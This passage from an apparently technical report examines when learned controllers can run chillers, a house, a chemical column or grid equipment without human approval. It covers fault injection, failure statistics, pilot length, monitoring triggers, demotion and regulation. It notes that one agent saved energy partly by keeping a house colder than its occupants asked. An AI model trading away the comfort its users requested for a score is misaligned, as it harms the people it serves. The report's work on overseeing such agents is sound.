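The calculation assumes that every day carries the same risk and that each day's result is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds in a plant. Ninety days in spring include no heatwave, and a sensor that starts to drift on Monday will probably still be wrong on Tuesday. If the agent retrains every night, the 90 days cover 90 slightly different policies.

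Running many units at once does not solve the problem either. The hotel's 104 units would accumulate more than 1,100 unit-days in 11 days, but they all run the same policy in the same weather, so one fault in the policy could affect them all at once.

Site staff also have to define what counts as a failure before the trial begins. Overheated servers are rare, so counting only those will reveal little in 90 days. Automatic handbacks and near misses are more common and provide earlier warning. If the agent is still working under approval, the count should include every dangerous proposal that an operator refused, because under monitoring alone operators will no longer approve proposals before they take effect.

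### Simulation, injected faults and fixed limits

Few sites will wait three years, but engineers can obtain some of the missing evidence in other ways.

A simulator can run 1,100 days in hours and include heatwaves and equipment failures that have never occurred at the real plant. But the real plant may behave differently from the simulator in the conditions that matter, so simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that there are none. Each failure found in simulation can become a test on the real system.

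In fault injection, engineers create a fault under controlled conditions and watch how the system responds. They might freeze a temperature reading, send a value in the wrong units, cut the connection to the cloud or delay a command by ten minutes. The test need not endanger the plant, because engineers can feed the false reading to the agent while a separate sensor protects the equipment.

The method is efficient because it separates how often faults happen from how often the safeguards miss them:

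harmful failures a year = faults a year × chance that the safeguards miss one

Suppose the maintenance records list about 12 sensor faults a year. If the safeguards catch all of 59 injected sensor faults, the chance of missing a fault is below 5% at 95% confidence, which implies fewer than 0.6 harmful failures a year (12 × 0.05). Engineers could run those tests in a week or two. One miss among the 59 would raise the upper limit to about 8%, or almost one failure a year. The estimate applies only to faults that resemble the injected ones, not to kinds that nobody thought to test.

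Communication faults are among the most important to test for. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. A lost command can also mislead an agent that keeps learning, so they recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. This is easy to test by blocking a command and checking that the agent leaves that hour out of its training.

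Fixed limits make some failures impossible, such as a setpoint outside its permitted range. For these failures, engineers only need to show that the check enforcing the limits works and that no command can bypass it. The long trial then only has to cover failures the limits cannot prevent, such as a bad combination of permitted settings.

### How long a performance pilot must run

Even if an agent does no harm, it should have control only if it performs better than the rules it replaces. Energy savings are hard to measure because nobody can observe how much energy the building would have used on the same day under the old controller. Engineers estimate this with a baseline model, which is fitted on days when the old controller was running and predicts daily energy use from the weather.

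Guideline 14, from the American heating and cooling engineers' society ASHRAE, relates the length of a pilot to the uncertainty in the result. Apart from a small correction that adds at most a few days here, the relation is

U = t × 1.26 × CV × √(n / (n′ × m)) / F

- U is the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving, so 0.5 means "to within half its size".
- t sets the confidence level: 1 for 68%, and about 2 for 95%.
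- CV is the baseline model's typical daily error, as a fraction of average daily use.
- n is the number of days of baseline data.
- n′ is the number of independent days that those data are worth.
- m is the number of days in the pilot.
- F is the saving, as a fraction of baseline use.

The baseline days are worth fewer independent days because errors persist. If the model is too high today, it will probably be too high tomorrow. With ρ for the correlation between one day's error and the next,

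n′ = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Ali and colleagues apply the relation to a second hotel in their project, with a daily model error of 8.6%, 365 baseline days and a correlation of 0.70. The year of data is then worth only 365 × 0.30 / 1.70 ≈ 64 independent days. Measuring a 10% saving to within half its size at 68% confidence takes

m = (1 × 1.26 × 0.086 / (0.5 × 0.10))² × 365 / 64 ≈ 27 days

or about four weeks. A 5% saving is half as large, so it takes four times as long: about 107 days, which Ali and colleagues round to four months.

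These standards are modest. If the four-week pilot measured a 10% saving, the estimated range would be 5% to 15%, with about a one in three chance that the true saving lies outside it. At 95% confidence, that pilot would need about 100 days and the other more than 400. Running the agent only on alternate days doubles the calendar time, although the days in between provide a direct comparison that partly makes up for the delay.

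The pilot also gets longer as the baseline model ages. Seven to eleven months after training, the hotel model's daily error ranged from 8.6% to 13.1%. At 13.1%, the pilot takes 62 days instead of 27.

The relation covers random errors but not consistent errors in one direction. In one 43-day check, the hotel model's total was off by 7.85%, because in December 2025 the hotel used 26% more energy than it had a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity. An error of that size could account for most of an apparent 10% saving, or hide most of a real one. Adding more recent data to the model reduced the error in a later comparison from 6.05% to 1.38%. A site should therefore check the baseline model on recent days under the old controller before the pilot starts.

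### A month in an occupied house

A measured energy saving may also reflect poorer service. The field test by Mulayim and colleagues in the Indiana house illustrates this well because it reports comfort as well as energy. It compared the learning agent with model predictive control, which used a fixed model of the house that engineers had fitted beforehand. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead with the same simple type of thermal model.

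The predictive controller ran in February and March 2023, and the agent in January and February 2025. The researchers excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation, which left 23 days for each, and 65 days of ordinary control from the winter of 2022–23.

| | Ordinary control | Predictive control | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% confidence interval) | — | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.3%) |
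| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | — | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Excluding the benefit of keeping the house colder, as in the second row, reduces the agent's saving from 20.9% to 8.0%. This suggests that more than half of the original saving came from lower indoor temperatures. The occupants had asked for an average of 19.5 °C. Practitioners usually accept at most 10% predicted dissatisfaction, a limit that the predictive controller just met and the agent exceeded.

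The difference in energy savings between the two controllers was not statistically significant on either basis. The evidence for the agent's savings is also weaker, because the predictive controller alternated with ordinary control during one winter, while the agent's results came two years later. Adjusting for temperature cannot account for every other change in the house or its occupants' habits.

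Starting the agent was difficult. The team first planned to use an existing learning controller called Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable and had to modify it heavily. The new agent first learned by imitating records of the existing heating controls. The setpoint had barely changed in those records, so they showed little about how the house responds when it does. When the agent took over, it gave almost no weight to indoor temperature and let the house get quite cold. It corrected most of this on the first day by learning from the results.

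A fixed rule prevented either controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. With that limit, the worst likely result of a bad setpoint was a chilly house whose occupants could complain. It was therefore reasonable to start with an imperfect agent acting without approval, though this would have been unacceptable in a server room.

Failures of outside services and measuring equipment interrupted the agent five times, and it lost about seven days of operation. Each interruption took half a day to two days of work to fix. The researchers estimate that installing the agent in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for the predictive controller, but even one engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. A thorough trial in every house would therefore be too expensive, so a supplier would have to gather evidence across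 many houses and set strict, fixed limits for the agent in each house.

### Yokogawa's chemical plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has put a learned controller in charge of more hazardous equipment. Yokogawa (2022) reports testing it with the chemical company JSR on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow could upset the process. Neither PID loops nor the plant's more advanced controls could handle these changes, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

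The agent took over this manual task and drove the valves directly for 35 days, or 840 hours, in January and February 2022. The project had begun 18 months earlier, and the companies increased the agent's authority in stages:

1. They trained the agent in a simulator built from the plant's design data.
2. They compared its choices with past records, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory.
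3. They connected it to the plant's control system. The existing interlocks, which block operations under unsafe conditions, stayed in place, and staff had a planned response to a malfunction of the agent.

According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the agent's proposed valve settings by hand before it received direct control. This let staff see how its choices affected the real column.

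According to the 2022 report, only monitoring was necessary during the 35 days, and people basically did not have to intervene. According to the later account, the agent moved the valves in ways the operators had not considered, and several of them telephoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop it. The column came to no harm, but in an emergency each call would have delayed the decision. Operators should know in advance that they may stop an agent without asking anyone.

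The agent continued after a maintenance shutdown, and its owner, ENEOS Materials (formerly JSR's rubber business), formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable operation with no problems observed, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. This is far better evidence than 35 days in winter because it covers every season.

The steam used to hold the liquid level fell by 40% compared with manual control, but this figure doesn't cover the whole plant. Yokogawa gives no margin of error and did not alternate between the agent and the operators, so the comparison is less reliable than the one in the chiller plants. The company's accounts also don't report how often the interlocks acted. One of the plant's staff puts the agent's reliability at 100%, but a year without failures is still consistent with an underlying rate of up to three a year.

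Monitoring alone was easier to justify at this plant than one might expect from the word "autonomous", because the agent controlled only two valves on one column, independent safety equipment was in place, and staff could return to the normal control system at any time.

### Newer deployments

Yokogawa's method has since been applied to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction, with each phase covering more of the process, and a detailed evaluation that was still under way. Cook (2025) reports reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity use.

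In November 2026 Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Learned controllers will be easier to install in plants whose control systems already support them. The evidence from Yokkaichi will be harder to transfer to a different column, because the hazards and the time until harm will differ.

Su and colleagues collected other public cases in buildings and power generation.

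| Deployment | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS | Pilots at small data centres | Nearly 12% less electricity a year |
| Heating and cooling of a commercial building in northern Europe | 15,000 m² | 54% lower spending |
| Combustion in Chinese coal-fired power stations | Four stations, in tests of 1 to 1.5 hours | Efficiency gains of up to 0.52% |
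| Gas turbine tuning by DEWA and Siemens Energy | Four turbines | Potential for lower emissions and less seasonal tuning |

These results are hard to compare. In the northern European building, the engineers also studied the site and interviewed its managers about known problems, so the agent may not have produced the whole 54%. The 90-minute tests can show that a controller improves combustion, but they reveal almost nothing about rare failures.

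None of these agents runs a transmission grid. Su and colleagues consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for protection relays, which must respond to every kind of fault within milliseconds, and for the central dispatch of power stations, where breaking a limit even occasionally is unacceptable. They expect better sensing, communication and algorithms to make it suitable for more uses. For now, the case for relying on monitoring alone is much stronger in cooling than in grid control.

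### How few studies reach real buildings

In Wang and Hong's review, 11% of studies reached a real building, but that figure doesn't reflect how long the tests lasted, and many were short. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, which lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. Even if the four agents had been identical and had run all 43 days without a failure, the daily failure rate could still have been as high as 6.7%.

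Ali and colleagues compare five earlier heating and cooling projects. They list two as deployed with a frozen policy, one as a laboratory test and two as never deployed. They report no formal verification of savings for any of the five, although the DeepMind and Trane trials did compare the agent with the old rules on alternate days. Companies also have little reason to announce failed trials. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for the number of days its agent has run without approval, the number of sites, and a list of every time someone had to take over.

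### What to monitor afterwards

Passing the tests justifies autonomy under the tested conditions, so site staff then have to check that those conditions still hold. Four measures cover most of what can go wrong. The triggers in the table are examples that each site can adjust.

| Measure | What to record | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | Number, size and duration, next to the old controller's figures | Six in a week when two are normal |
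| Drift | The gap between the agent's predictions and the readings that follow | A monthly average error twice as large as in the pilot |
| Overrides | Who intervened, when and why | Any safety stop, or three interventions for the same reason |
| Time in fallback | Hours under the old rules, and the weather at the time | More than 10% of a month |

The number of constraint violations varies by chance, so a trigger set too low will demote a sound agent. If violations happen independently at an average of two a week, a trigger of six or more in a week will go off by chance about once in 60 weeks, and a trigger of four or more about once in seven. A single serious violation should be enough to demote the agent.

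Drift in the predictions can reveal a gradual fault, such as scale in a chiller, while the agent still keeps temperatures normal. Ali and colleagues plan to monitor drift by comparing recent data with older data over a period whose length adjusts automatically. A site can also set plausible ranges for the agent's learned parameters. In the Indiana house, this check would have flagged the sunshine parameter as soon as it turned negative.

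A rising number of **overrides** suggests that the agent is getting worse or that operators have stopped trusting it. A falling number may mean that the agent has improved, or only that operators have stopped watching it, as people tend to do with machines that rarely fail. Repeating the response drills can help distinguish improvement from inattention.

**Time in fallback** affects both safety and savings. If the Indiana house had returned to ordinary control during its seven lost days out of 30, the agent's 20.9% saving would have fallen to about 16% over the month. If an agent returns control to the old rules every hot afternoon, its average results will overstate its performance because the old rules handle the hardest hours.

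Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. The hotel software writes every abnormal event to an error file, so an empty file could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the software has stopped writing. Staff could tell which if they triggered a harmless test error each day and checked that it appeared in the file.

### Demotion and new trials

When a measure crosses its trigger, the software should hand back control immediately, before anyone investigates. The agent can then return to working under approval until engineers find the cause. Demotion should be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion loses a few days of savings, while a late one could destroy the equipment. The hotel's software already does part of this by automatically demoting a unit after too many violations.

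Some changes call for new tests even when every measure looks normal.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The policy that passed is no longer the one running | Replay of recorded days, injected faults, and a short period under approval |
| New or repaired equipment | The plant may respond differently to the same command | Small test changes to each setpoint, then the response-time test |
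| New season | The agent has not run in this weather | A period under approval whenever conditions are outside the tested range |
| New sensors or control software | Units, limits or priorities may be wrong | Injected faults and a check of every command limit |
| New staff or shift patterns | Operators may take longer to respond | Unannounced drills |

A seasonal restriction can limit the agent's authority without stopping it altogether. If the agent passed its trial at outdoor temperatures between 5 and 25 °C, it can keep its authority within that range and request approval when it is 33 °C outside. The site can widen the range as the agent runs on more hot days.

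Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of how the Yokkaichi plant handled such a change. In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same control model could remain in use after modifications during the maintenance shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. It later said that a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown. If the model was the same, the following year of operation adds to the evidence from the first 35 days. Otherwise, that year is a separate trial, and the earlier run is weaker evidence about the version the plant adopted.

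Nightly retraining makes it impossible to run a full trial of every version, so the site's operators have to approve the update procedure instead. The procedure needs automatic tests for each new version and a limit on how far that version may depart from an approved one. The limit should be measured from the last version that passed a full trial. If it were measured from the previous night's version, and each version could move a valve by one percentage point more than the one before, the agent could be 30 points away from its tested behaviour after a month.

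The count of clean days should also restart after any major change to the policy. If an agent changes substantially every 30 days, its running record can never establish a daily failure rate below about 9.5%, so the site has to rely mainly on fixed limits, injected faults and a fast handback.

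## What laws and official guidance ask for

An agent that passes a site's own tests may still have to comply with outside rules. The European Union's AI Act and the reliability standards for North American power grids bind the organisations they cover. The other documents in this section are advice or voluntary standards, which become compulsory only if a regulator, insurer or contract requires them. None of the documents prescribes a level of autonomy for a chiller plant in an ordinary office. Existing laws on matters such as workplace safety and water hygiene apply whether a person or an agent chooses the setpoints.

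### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on autonomy is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cyber-security agency, published with eight other agencies on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

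Four of its recommendations affect the choice of level:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays in the AI's response.
- Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs become unsafe or too inaccurate.
- Log the AI's decisions under an identity that no ordinary user or machine shares. If the agent uses an engineer's account, nobody can tell later who sent a setpoint of 47 °F.
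- Keep people responsible for functional safety, which in this guidance means the physical safety of people and property.

The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". In the earlier server-room example, the room had been warming for six minutes before the alarm sounded.

The guidance doesn't define "human-in-the-loop" as approval of every action. Staff can put an adviser's recommendations through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI actively updates the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. The NSA, one of the nine agencies, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions" in its announcement (NSA, 2025). A site could reasonably follow this advice with an agent that adjusts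 water temperatures by itself but waits for approval before stopping a chiller. Under the grading procedure, the agent would be fully autonomous for the first action and human-in-the-loop for the second.

The agencies' examples are more conservative than that. For the supervisory layer, where a chiller-plant agent would sit, the agencies list fault detection, maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators, but no agent that writes setpoints. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. That works for a system that only gives advice, but an agent with write authority needs a way to send commands into the network. Google's 2018 system sent its commands from the cloud. A site can reduce its exposure by running the agent on its own premises, or by opening a single channel that accepts only a few setpoints within fixed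 limits.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
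- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state, with a button or a similar procedure.

None of these requirements calls for a person to approve each action in advance, so a fully autonomous agent can comply. In a chiller plant, stopping in a safe state also requires a working way to hand back control. A stop button alone is weak evidence of effective oversight, because people often miss rare errors.

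Organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties under Article 26. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The operators at the Yokogawa plant who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the agent evidently did not know they had the authority to do so.

### Which controllers are high-risk

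A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this entry. The operator must be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. The AI must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, for example by detecting dangerous faults or triggering a safe stop. The entry does not cover systems that only inform people or improve efficiency. An independent backup that could prevent the harm counts in favour of a lower classification.

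The European Commission issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for consultation in May and appears not to have adopted a final version by December. Even the final version will not be binding, and according to the draft, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

Adding a human approval step does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. However, some of the Commission's examples seem to depend on whether the system or a person acts. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. A tool that warns a grid control room of possible outages is not high-risk, partly because it leaves the response to the operator.

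The table applies the draft to four controllers. The results are an interpretation, not legal rulings.

| Controller | Could its operator be a designated critical entity? | Does the agent directly protect against physical harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office chiller plant | Very unlikely | No, it saves energy | Not high-risk |
| District heating | Yes | Only if engineers give it a protective role | Usually not high-risk |
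| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Usually not, if separate controls prevent overheating | Usually not high-risk |
| Grid switching | Yes | Arguably, because it prevents overloads | Possibly high-risk |

The office chiller meets neither condition. Even a hospital that a member state had designated as critical would probably fall outside this entry, because health care is not a listed sector. If a manufacturer builds the agent into a chiller, the product route still needs checking, especially if the agent helps to prevent dangerous pressure. That route applies when the product needs an independent safety assessment.

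District heating sends hot water from a central plant to many buildings. The Commission counts both district heating and district cooling as heating supply. An agent that lowers the water temperature to save fuel is an optimiser. If it also shuts a pump when pressure becomes dangerous, it has a safety function. Independent relief valves and temperature limiters would support the argument that the agent is not what keeps the network safe.

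A failure during a cold spell is harder to classify, because it could leave thousands of homes without heat without damaging any pipes. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can also be a safety component because its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its intended purpose. The draft's infrastructure chapter is narrower and requires the system to perform one of the protective functions it lists. Its only heating example is a patrol robot, which doesn't settle how to classify a heating controller. An operator who wants to rely on the narrower reading should at least show that the old controls can keep homes warm after the agent fails.

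Data-centre cooling falls between two of the Commission's examples. The Commission classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that optimises the network. A cooling agent resembles the network optimiser as long as separate equipment protects the servers from the agent's mistakes.

The grid-switching agent is the hardest case to classify. Its developers could argue that it only reduces the cost of congestion, since relays protect the lines. But a relay prevents damage by disconnecting a line, which may overload others, while the agent is meant to prevent the initial overload. The Commission's examples conflict. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, yet another example excludes anomaly detection when an operator checks the results. If monitoring can be high-risk,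 there is an even stronger case for classifying an agent that switches lines by itself as high-risk, and a grid company should plan for that outcome. The case for excluding an advisory tool such as GridOptions is better, but not certain to succeed.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to any of these controllers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements, but at that point no standard gave this presumption for human oversight.

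According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a municipal heating company needs to know whether it counts as a public authority.

It is unclear how this exemption would apply to an agent that retrains every night. A new policy from an unchanged training procedure might not be a significant change in design, but giving write authority to an agent that previously only advised probably would be. For systems already covered by the high-risk rules, the Act lets a provider describe planned changes from learning in its first assessment, so that they don't require another one. A site with a learning agent should therefore keep a written description of what may change and within what limits. This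 would also help staff decide when to repeat tests.

### NERC and the control room

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid. They are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, and companies that break them can be fined. The standards determine who is responsible for the grid while a learned controller is running, but they don't set a level of autonomy for the controller.

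The standard PER-003 requires a transmission company to staff its real-time control positions with certified operators, and TOP-001 requires it to act, directly or by instructing others, to keep its part of the grid reliable. An agent cannot hold a certificate or take over that duty. The standards still allow automatic action, such as the relays and automatic generation control that grids have long used, but the company would be responsible if its agent switched the wrong line.

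TOP-001 also requires an assessment of the grid's actual and potential condition at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acted every five minutes could change the network up to six times between assessments 30 minutes apart. The company would need to assess the grid more often, or test each change before the agent made it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning in real-time operations as support that gives operators information and recommendations. This corresponds to human-operated control.

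NERC's cyber-security standards, known as CIP, fit learning systems less well. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, notes that the standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. One of them, CIP-010, requires companies to record a baseline for important computers, including the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering this baseline.

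This gap is real, although both firms sell services to utilities and have an interest in finding gaps. New neural-network weights can change every decision without changing the program's version number. A grid company should therefore record each policy file as a separate item, with its test results and the name of the person who approved it.

### Functional-safety and controllability standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets a maximum failure rate for each level. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1, the least strict level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

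It would be hard to prove this for a learned controller by running it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours (34 years) of operation without one. Yokogawa's 840 hours would be enough only to show a rate below about 360 times that limit. The standard also requires a controlled development process, with evidence linking each safety requirement to the design and its tests. Engineers can't easily trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network.

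The practical solution is to keep the agent out of the safety function. IEC 61508 allows an ordinary control system to stay outside the safety system if the two are separate and independent. Engineers must then consider how the controller could fail dangerously, and may not assume that it fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record.

Even when an agent has no safety role, the separate cut-out must be more reliable if the agent makes dangerous mistakes more often. Suppose an agent's mistakes would overheat a vessel once every two years if nothing intervened, and the owner accepts one such event in 100 years. The cut-out must then fail no more than once in 50 demands, which falls within SIL 1. If the mistakes would overheat the vessel every year, the cut-out could fail no more than once in 100 demands, which is the boundary with SIL 2.

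ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect. Most chiller-plant agents would belong in the indirect group, because they can change how often a cut-out has to act. Another criterion is whether engineers can assess the technology with existing safety methods. A small frozen policy would be easier to assess than one that retrains every night.

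ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) deals with controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an AI system and how. Its framework covers four matters that a chiller plant would have to address:

- **Observing the agent's state.** The screen should show which controller is in charge, its current commands, and when a stopped chiller may restart.
- **Transferring control.** Engineers should define each step and measure its cost, including the time taken and any lost cooling.
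- **Uncertainty during a transfer.** The plant needs a response if, for example, the screen shows the old rules in charge while a chiller still follows the agent.
- **Testing.** Engineers should check that the transfer works under realistic conditions.

These demands apply at every level where the agent does more than advise, and they matter most when nobody approves its actions. TS 8200 is voluntary, but a buyer can write it into a contract. The contract should also name the plant's own tests, because CISA and its partners observe that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment.

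### The agencies' caution and unattended cooling

Google let an agent run data-centre cooling without human approval of each action seven years before the agencies advised operators to limit such control. The agencies have good reason to be cautious, because their readers include water companies and power stations, where a mistake can harm the public. Letting an agent change settings also gives attackers another way to reach the equipment, and operators may lose the skills they need when the agent fails. Google has published too little about its results to show that these worries are exaggerated.

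The agencies also advise owners to check whether established technology would do the job before they choose AI. Zhao and colleagues' simulation without storage suggests that it would for some chiller plants, where an agent would add risk and offer little benefit.

The argument for running cooling systems unattended is that water temperatures usually change over minutes, fixed limits can block extreme commands, and control can return to the old rules. Approving every setpoint change would also overwhelm an operator. In the server-room example, only the automatic handback was fast enough, so requiring a person to act could have made that room less safe.

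Google's safeguards already included several measures that the agencies now recommend, such as automatic failover. The main remaining disagreement is whether those measures can replace human approval. They probably can for small setpoint changes in a plant with independent protection, and the agencies' focus on critical decisions does not rule this out. Grid switching deserves more caution because a bad switch can overload other lines within minutes, and there may be no rule-based controller ready to take over.
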